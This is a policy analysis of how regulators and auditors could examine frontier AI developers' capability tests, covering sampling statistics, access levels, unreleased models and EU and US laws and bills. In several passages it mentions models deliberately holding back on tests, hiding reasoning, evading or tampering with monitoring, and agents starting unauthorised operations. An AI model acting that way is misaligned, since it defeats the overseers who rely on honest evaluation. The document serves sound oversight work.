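The examiner would next ask what the company has already checked. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides what internal auditors could examine into the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) and governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, while audits of governance are cheaper and stay current longer. An examiner could therefore rely on a year-old internal audit of who may approve a launch, but not on a year-old audit of how well the testers elicit a model's abilities.

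Examiners may find little to read at some companies. The same paper found little evidence in late 2025 that developers' assurance work covered governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found frameworks that did not mention internal or external audit. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit, and said it was unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

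Anthropic has something close to internal audit for some of its claims. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the company's 2025 report on sabotage risk, and METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of that review. For the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 write a review and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An AI reviewer can read far more than a human team. But this one was reviewing a report about the risks of Anthropic's own models, so an examiner should treat its review as a source of leads, not as assurance.

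Before relying on an internal team, the examiner should repeat a few of its checks. Reading the team's findings may make it less candid, which is why inspectors of toxicology laboratories normally don't read such findings. An examiner of AI developers probably has to read them, at least until somebody has shown that these teams do good work.

### Tracing, rerunning and pushing harder

To trace a result, the examiner picks one claim in the developer's report and works backwards through the scoring to the raw records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows what this can reveal. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate. It agreed that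 the risk was very low, but only on the basis of later evidence, including METR's own tests. It recommended a larger survey with different wording and finer answer options.

The examiner has to choose the records, since a developer could pick flattering ones. A random sample can be small. If the developer has misscored 5% of its transcripts, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. But transcripts are less informative if training has taught a model to leave things out of its reasoning. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes studying a developer's internal incidents along with whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour.

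Rerunning tests shows whether the developer ran them as it described. Suppose a developer reports 40 evaluations and has misdescribed four of them. An examiner who reruns 10 at random has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and rerunning 20 raises the chance to 95%. The developer has to keep the exact version of the model it tested, along with the tools and settings. The two sides should also agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a discrepancy, because scores vary by chance.

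A rerun repeats any weakness in the original elicitation, so the examiner should then try to beat the developer's score. The examiner could use a version of the model that does not refuse, train it further, build better tools or allow more time. If a small team raises the score substantially in a few weeks, the developer's elicitation was inadequate, however thorough its written procedures were. If the team fails, that is weaker evidence that the elicitation was adequate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria before they see results. This protects the company from an examiner who keeps trying new scoring methods until one produces an alarming result.

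### Common tasks, interviews and deadlines

The examiner would send each developer the same model and the same sealed set of tasks, then compare their results, as bank supervisors compare banks' estimates for the same loan. The tasks would have to stay secret. Brundage and colleagues would have companies commit not to keep test material or train on it without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting canaries, distinctive pieces of text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the material.

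The closest thing to a trial of such an examination is METR's Frontier Risk Report, which tested models from four companies. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the exercise's design. A regulator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about offending the companies.

When the minutes are brief, interviews can show how a decision was made. An examiner might ask each tester separately what result would have changed their mind, then ask the managers the same question. Different answers would suggest that nobody had settled the criterion in advance. METR has interviewed staff in several of its reviews, so this step is well established, although the companies agreed to every interview.

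At the end, the examiner writes up what the examination covered and left out, how confident they are in the conclusions, and what the developer should fix. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors at set points and put its objections on the record. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report came close to this process. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version, which took into account revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

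METR could not set a deadline for corrections, as the ECB does for banks. Deadlines for AI developers would have to be short, because at Anthropic's pace of releases, a company given six months to fix a test could release two more models before the deadline. A better rule would require the company to correct the test before relying on it again.

### When to move from reading to testing

Reading records costs much less than repeating tests, so an examiner would normally begin by reviewing the developer's process, as bank supervisors do, and repeat tests when there is a reason. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* calls for independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution's incentives threaten a credible review. Any finding on biological weapons meets all three conditions, so it would be sensible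 to repeat at least a few of the tests for biological weapons capabilities in every examination.

For other findings, something in the records would have to prompt the rerun. The logs might not match the published figure, or a score might fall just short of the threshold. The developer might have changed the scoring after seeing the results, or have no evidence for one of its declared assumptions. An unexpectedly low score would also justify a rerun, because new models usually do better than old ones, and a drop may mean that the testers elicited less of the model's capability or that the model held back. An incident in which a model did something the developer had said it couldn't do would justify a rerun too.

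The examiner could first rerun the test in question, then a random sample of others if the original result did not hold up. If the developer refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. Some reruns should happen at random, without a trigger, because a developer could otherwise learn to produce records that never trigger one.

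The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, describes how third parties can supplement its members' internal assessments "where appropriate". This leaves the company to decide when outside testing is appropriate, whereas in an examination the examiner decides.

### A worked example: no successes in 50 attempts

Suppose a developer has its model try to take over a simulated company network 50 times. It fails every time, and the developer reports that the model lacks the ability. (All the details here are invented.)

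If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. The highest rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

So the model might succeed in about 6% of attempts. At that rate, a hacker who made another 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. The developer's result therefore rules out very little of the risk from an attack that someone can easily repeat.

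To bring the limit down to 1%, the developer would need n failures in a row, where 0.99^n is at most 0.05. That gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 attempts without a success. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995. A handy approximation is that the limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

These figures can be too optimistic if the attempts were not independent. For example, the 50 attempts might have been five tries at each of ten networks, and the model might reliably break into some kinds of network and never into others. Examiners would then learn little more from five tries at a network than from one. If the model broke into none of the ten networks, it might still be able to break into as many as 26% of similar ones.

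More attempts don't make up for weak elicitation, because the limit applies only to the model as the testers set it up. Suppose the model succeeds in 0.2% of attempts with the developer's basic tools and in 20% with better ones. With the basic tools, there is a 55% chance that it would fail all 299 attempts, and the developer could then truthfully report a limit of 1%. An examiner would learn more from ten attempts with the better tools, which would produce at least one success 89% of the time.

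The examiner should ask about the setup before asking for more attempts. It would first request a log of every attempt the developer started, including any it discarded. Suppose there were 53, and the developer discarded three because of technical faults. If the model got into the network in one of those three by working around a crashed tool, the claim that it lacks the ability is wrong.

Next, the examiner would look at how each attempt ended. If 20 attempts ran out of tokens when the model was most of the way through the task, the token limit stopped it, and the examiner should ask for longer runs. If the model refused in 15, the examiner should ask the developer to test a version without the safeguards. The developer's testers should also be able to detect this kind of skill in a model known to have it. Toxicologists use a similar check, called a positive control, in which they run a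 test on a substance known to be toxic.

The examiner would run new attempts only after that, with different tools and perhaps some further training. With deeper access, the examiner could also look at the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues say allow more precise estimates from fewer samples. This method probably helps more with short answers than with a break-in that takes hundreds of steps.

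The examiner should also ask how the developer's strongest unreleased model did on the same networks. If it broke in on ten of 50 attempts, the released model is close to having the skill and might need only better tools. If the examination turns up nothing, the examiner could accept a narrower finding than the original, namely that the model rarely or never breaks into these networks with the best setup two teams could devise.

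### Levels of access and levels of confidence

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things evaluators can be given: access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access to the model lets evaluators ask it questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, and lets evaluators train it on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the internals.

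They combine these into three access levels. AL1 gives black-box access, including to versions without safeguards, with minimal information about training and internal tests. They suggest this level for minor updates. AL2 adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's test methods, and might suit a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, and details of the training data. At AL1 and AL2, evaluators get at least 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. At AL3, they get longer.

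This grouping is better suited to an outsider testing the model than to an examiner auditing the developer's tests. The examiner needs the full transcripts and internal reports from the first day but may never need white-box access. Charnock and colleagues say that companies can offer different levels for different kinds of access, so a regulator could ask for AL3 information with AL1 or AL2 access to the model. Time would still be a constraint because, as they point out, extra information is of little use to evaluators who have no time to read it.

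Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale for how much confidence an audit justifies. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on the auditors' access, and also on how long they stay and how much they accept without checking. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
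| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

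Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An audit of an evaluation system needs at least AAL-2, because at AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's claims, which are what a regulator wants to check. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Companies have such incentives with findings on biological weapons, so these findings, which are the most important, may need a kind of audit that doesn't yet exist.

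In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. METR's 11 weeks of work on Anthropic's research speed resembled AAL-2 in length and access to non-public data, but it covered one question at one company and estimated a rate of progress rather than rerunning tests for dangerous capabilities. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that his new organisation planned pilot audits.

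### Protecting secrets and model weights

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving examiners access. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are among a company's most valuable possessions, and a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. Even with limited access, evaluators who see word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design. Those who test its safety filters learn how to get past them, and someone who examines several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

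Most steps of an examination, however, don't require direct access to the model's weights. Reading logs and minutes, tracing results and interviewing staff involve sensitive information but not the model itself. For reruns and further training, examiners can send instructions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive documents in on-site reading rooms, with screened staff, escorts and temporary accounts that record what each person opens. Examiners would see only what their task required, and the company would separate duties so that no one person had access to everything.

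Separating examiners' duties can make problems harder to detect. If one examiner reads the test results and another reads the minutes, neither may notice that a manager changed a threshold the day after a bad score. Someone senior has to see both, and that person would be the main target for a thief or a rival. It would be safer to separate access to the weights and training methods, which an examiner rarely needs, than to split up the evidence behind a single finding.

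METR already works under similar restrictions, with six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A small organisation can therefore follow such rules, though a regulator with hundreds of staff would find them harder to enforce.

The examiner also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, could let the examiner test a model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. For now, the examiner may have to run secret tests on the developer's computers and rely on a promise that nobody there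 will look at the questions.

The fear of leaks is a strong argument against copying weights or training methods to a government server, but a much weaker one against letting a few people read test records in a locked room, which developers have already allowed.

### Timing and unreleased models

An examination tied to public release would miss models that a company keeps for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* recounts a November 2026 Axios report, citing more than two dozen people, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

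The sources were anonymous, but more specific evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's report on Anthropic covered three recent unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. Leaving out such models can also change a company's conclusions. Infobae reported that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration of the company's progress at 1.7 times, while METR put it at 1.9 times and attributed the difference to data from unreleased models.

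Outside testing has sometimes come too late even for models released to the public. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that external safety tests were completed after broad internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper recommends that developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

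That would catch dangerous models earlier, but a developer could argue for weeks about what "substantially" means. If the report had to come before anyone could use the model, staff would be under pressure to finish it quickly, just as they are before a launch. Examinations at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, would avoid that pressure because no release would depend on them, but they would leave some models unexamined for months. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months. A fixed schedule is safe only if the developer's safeguards are already strong enough for the models it expects to build before the next examination, which becomes harder to ensure as progress speeds up.

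Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in how a model is set up. An AI regulator could add a short monthly list of the most capable models in internal use, with their scores on a few agreed tests. The examiners would return early if there were a large jump in those scores.

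METR's Frontier Risk Report shows that periodic examination of unreleased models is possible. In February and March 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This access was not tied to a release. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months. Any of the companies could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have made the withdrawal public. A regulator should not offer that option, because a company with something to hide would be the most likely to use it.

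A finding should lapse between visits if the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues recommend listing the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model's version and safeguards. The examiner could specify that the finding on Mythos 5.2 no longer holds if Anthropic gives the model much better scientific tools, or if an unreleased model does far better in the same exercise. Anthropic would then have to tell the examiner about either change when it happened.

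## What the law lets regulators examine, and what is proposed

The European Commission can demand an AI developer's test records and run its own tests on the developer's models. In the United States, where the leading developers are based, officials mostly rely on what the companies publish or agree to show them. Several bills in Congress would change this, but their sponsors disagree about whether government staff or private firms should examine the developers' tests.

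### Europe's powers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office does most of the enforcement.

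Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical documents that the Act requires and for any other information it needs to check compliance. To examine the finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the Commission could probably ask for the graders' scores, the dated plan for the exercise and the reasons for the final decision.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. It can use this power when it can't tell from the documents whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. Before requesting access, it can question the developer about its internal testing.

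If the evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigations. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

As written, these powers allow something close to an audit of the whole evaluation system. But the three articles don't provide for officials to interview any employee they choose or sit in on meetings, so the Commission could learn what a company decided without hearing from a chemist on its staff who disagreed. Wills counts both interviews and attendance at meetings among a supervisor's information powers.

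The Act is also weaker on unreleased models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which may be before training ends. But most of the duties begin when the developer puts the model on the EU market. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research could argue that those duties did not apply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company would need a turnover of at least $20 billion for the maximum to reach $600 million, the fine needed in the earlier illustration of a developer's incentives.

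Most leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and, with some exceptions, have outsiders evaluate the model. They define their own risk tiers, so the Commission will often be checking a company against its own standard.

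### State laws

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write, follow and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is an early American example. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

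The law prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, but it gives no official a routine right to inspect the tests. California could therefore penalise a developer for departing from its published process, but it would probably learn of the departure only if an employee revealed it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company that earns $200 million a month makes in under four hours.

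New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The Act creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office will receive developers' disclosures and publish annual reports. The department is a promising choice because it already employs professional examiners. But the Act does not subject developers to the regular examinations that the department carries out at banks, so for now the examiners' skills will be of limited use.

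Illinois has gone further than either state on outside checks, and will require independent audits from 2028.

### Federal action without a standard

Congress has passed no comparable law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

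The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, also has a weak legal position. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June that Congress had never formally authorised it. A future Commerce Secretary could therefore shrink or close it without a vote in Congress.

Yet that same month the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the department did so because of the models' hacking abilities and had to "awkwardly use an export law". That description seems fair, since Congress had passed no law for halting a dangerous AI model. But Lieu, a California Democrat, has a reason to stress the awkwardness, because he is promoting a bill that would create a shutdown power for such cases.

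The government had not published a standard for measuring when a model's hacking ability was too dangerous. Without one, Anthropic could not have known in advance what result would lead to a suspension, and its rivals could not tell whether their own models would be suspended next. Outsiders could not judge whether the decision was right. Anthropic's own finding on CB-2 has the same flaw.

Officials could reply that a standard takes months to write, while a model that can break into important computer systems is dangerous immediately. This argument supports a short emergency order more than a long one. Officials who can act before they have a standard should have to explain the measurement they relied on soon afterwards.

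### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check whether the controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

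Banks organise internal control in a similar way, usually called the three lines of defence. The staff who lend and trade manage their own risks, a separate risk department sets limits and challenges them, and internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board. A bank therefore has two internal teams that check the risk-takers. The accord calls for only one and leaves out the equivalent of the risk department, which can tell a product manager before a launch that the risk is too high.

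A bank also has a supervisor, who can read the internal auditors' findings and order changes. The accord provides for no oversight beyond the company's own board. It creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

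Under these dates, each company will hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. This could be useful if the auditor gets to criticise the draft standards, but it could also leave the first audit without criteria.

The wording has also become vaguer. In September the auditor's job was to assess whether the controls worked. Now the internal team and the auditor will "monitor model safety", according to the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes. An auditor who helps monitor a model will find it harder to judge the monitoring impartially.

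The accord could still help, because it gives six companies a public deadline and brings outside auditors into firms that have allowed little review so far, such as SpaceX, which owns xAI. But each company will choose its auditor and decide what the auditor may see.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and two kinds of outside examination.

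The July bill would require each large developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The bill defines a large developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The audit would show whether the developer had run the tests it promised, but not whether those tests were useful.

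The bill would also require very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. This verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and could demand unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. The bill covers models used internally as well as released ones.

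The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days of deciding that new information or capabilities had invalidated an earlier finding.

Officials could examine the developer's evaluation system only indirectly. They could read the verifier's full report and supporting evidence on request, and order an extra assessment to reproduce a result, but the bill gives them no explicit power to run tests themselves. The drafting is also unclear in places. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the yearly compliance audit, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

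The bill's procedure after a bad finding is less satisfactory. The verifier recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. A developer that fails to file its response faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no explicit penalty for filing on time and declining to fix the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the bill let the developer decide whether to release a seriously threatening model.

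At the other extreme, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The company could get a hearing within weeks and then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill provides little between advice and an emergency order, whereas much of bank supervisors' work is ordering banks to correct weaknesses before they become emergencies.

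These emergency powers would replace improvised action like that taken in June. The bill would make them the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to explain a final order in writing and, if the Secretary had published methods for measuring the danger, attach a technical assessment that used them. A Secretary who never published any methods would avoid having to provide the assessment. Congress could remove this incentive not to publish by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

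The bill also tries to define how much risk is acceptable, which is unusual. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. A legislature should be making this decision, but the definition could permit a great deal of risk, because a verifier could accept more danger from a model with larger expected benefits. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the safeguards are adequate.

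The fines look small beside the profits from an early release. At $1 million a day, a single violation would have to continue for 600 days before the fines reached the $600 million in the earlier example. But the bill does punish knowingly false statements in a model's public report, and it sensibly exempts reasonable statements made in good faith so that companies aren't fined for honest mistakes.

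Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have stopped states from making their own rules on AI transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), her 19 November summary describes a version that would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

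### Other bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would use licensed verifiers. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

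Requiring approval before release gives officials much more leverage than a fine does, because a company that withholds records delays its own product. But it also ties the examination to the launch, so a model the company never releases may not be examined.

The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require a specified level of human oversight.

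Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs are sponsoring the draft with Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the draft a floor that leaves states free to adopt stronger protections.

The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). MeriTalk reports that developers would have to show the agency each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the review ran late, the developer could release the model anyway. That protects companies from endless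 delay, but if the agency were understaffed, models would be released before it had finished reviewing them. At Anthropic's pace of releases, a 60-day review would leave the agency little time between models.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast notes, it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Legislators should check any new bill against that case, since more serious incidents may also start inside a developer's own evaluations.

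Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a system that follows bank regulation more closely. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which is not yet a bill. Every AI company would need a charter and would have to renew it every ten years. Executives would certify the company's safety each quarter under penalty of perjury. The charter would give AI supervisors the leverage that Koonin thought they would lack. But Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a vote in Congress is a poor way to judge whether a company tests its models properly.

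Anthropic published its own outline of a law on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the outline's main elements. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". The government could block models that failed independent safety tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

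The power to block models partly addresses Julie Andersen Hill's objection that Anthropic's embedded evaluators could only investigate and report. A waiting period would also give examiners time to finish. Another critic, Representative Greg Casar, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. A ban would need examiners too, because somebody would have to measure whether a model was that powerful, and the developer would have even more to lose by reporting its own results honestly.

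The table compares the main laws, the accord and the two most detailed federal approaches.

| Law or proposal | Who examines | What they may see | Unreleased models | After a bad finding | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, or experts it appoints | Documents, other information and the model, including source code | Partly covered | Commission can request mitigations, restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforced since August 2026 |
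| California SB 53 | No routine examiner | Published frameworks and reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Summaries only | State can sue for penalties | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Disclosures and incident reports | Partly covered | State can sue for penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
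| White House accord | Auditor hired by each company | What the company agrees to show | Covered during training | Auditor reports to a board committee | None | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed verifier, whose evidence officials can read | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Covered | Verifier recommends corrections; Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Verifier hired within a year of the first licence |
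| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models, before internal or public use | Covered | Commerce can block a release | Civil penalties, plus liability for harm to others | Mostly 18 months after enactment |

### Private verifiers or government staff

The main arguments for licensed verifiers are expertise and flexibility. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the July bill, Andrew Freedman of the policy organisation Fathom argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks outside evaluation could quickly build capacity that the executive branch lacks.

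Pay is a large part of this argument, since private firms can pass the cost of their staff on to clients. They can also hire for a single project. An examination of biological tests might need two virologists for a month, and an agency would find it hard to recruit them as permanent staff.

Gottheimer disagrees, arguing that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter most for findings on weapons. A test of whether a model could help a well-funded team make a new pathogen may depend on classified knowledge of what such teams have tried. But private contractors routinely get clearances, so the lack of them is more a delay than a permanent obstacle. His point about capacity is harder to dismiss, because few organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside.

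The government also has a capacity problem. In its comments on OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that a requirement to assess models would be effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. Money may not be the main difficulty. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre. Even if the deepest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe cost $10 million a year per company, the government could examine six companies for $60 million a year. However, the July bill specifies no budget for the new Under Secretary, and the fees it charges developers would pay only for keeping a register of developers.

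A competitive market may also be hard to create with so few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If three verifiers shared six clients equally, each would have two, and losing one over a harsh report would halve a verifier's income. Verifiers would be in a worse position than the credit rating agencies before 2008, which had many issuers as potential clients.

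The July bill deals with this through disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules, but the developer would still choose its verifier. The bill already allows repeat assessments. If the Under Secretary also assigned the verifiers and paid them from a levy on developers, the arrangement would be much closer to the pollution audit reform that worked in Gujarat.

Freedman's proposal would hold verifiers accountable for outcomes mostly through licensing. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but could keep it if it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix. This exception encourages verifiers to report weaknesses candidly, but perhaps also to list many trivial ones. Victims of a catastrophe could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.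 Without some immunity, firms might refuse to do the work. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep its licence for decades.

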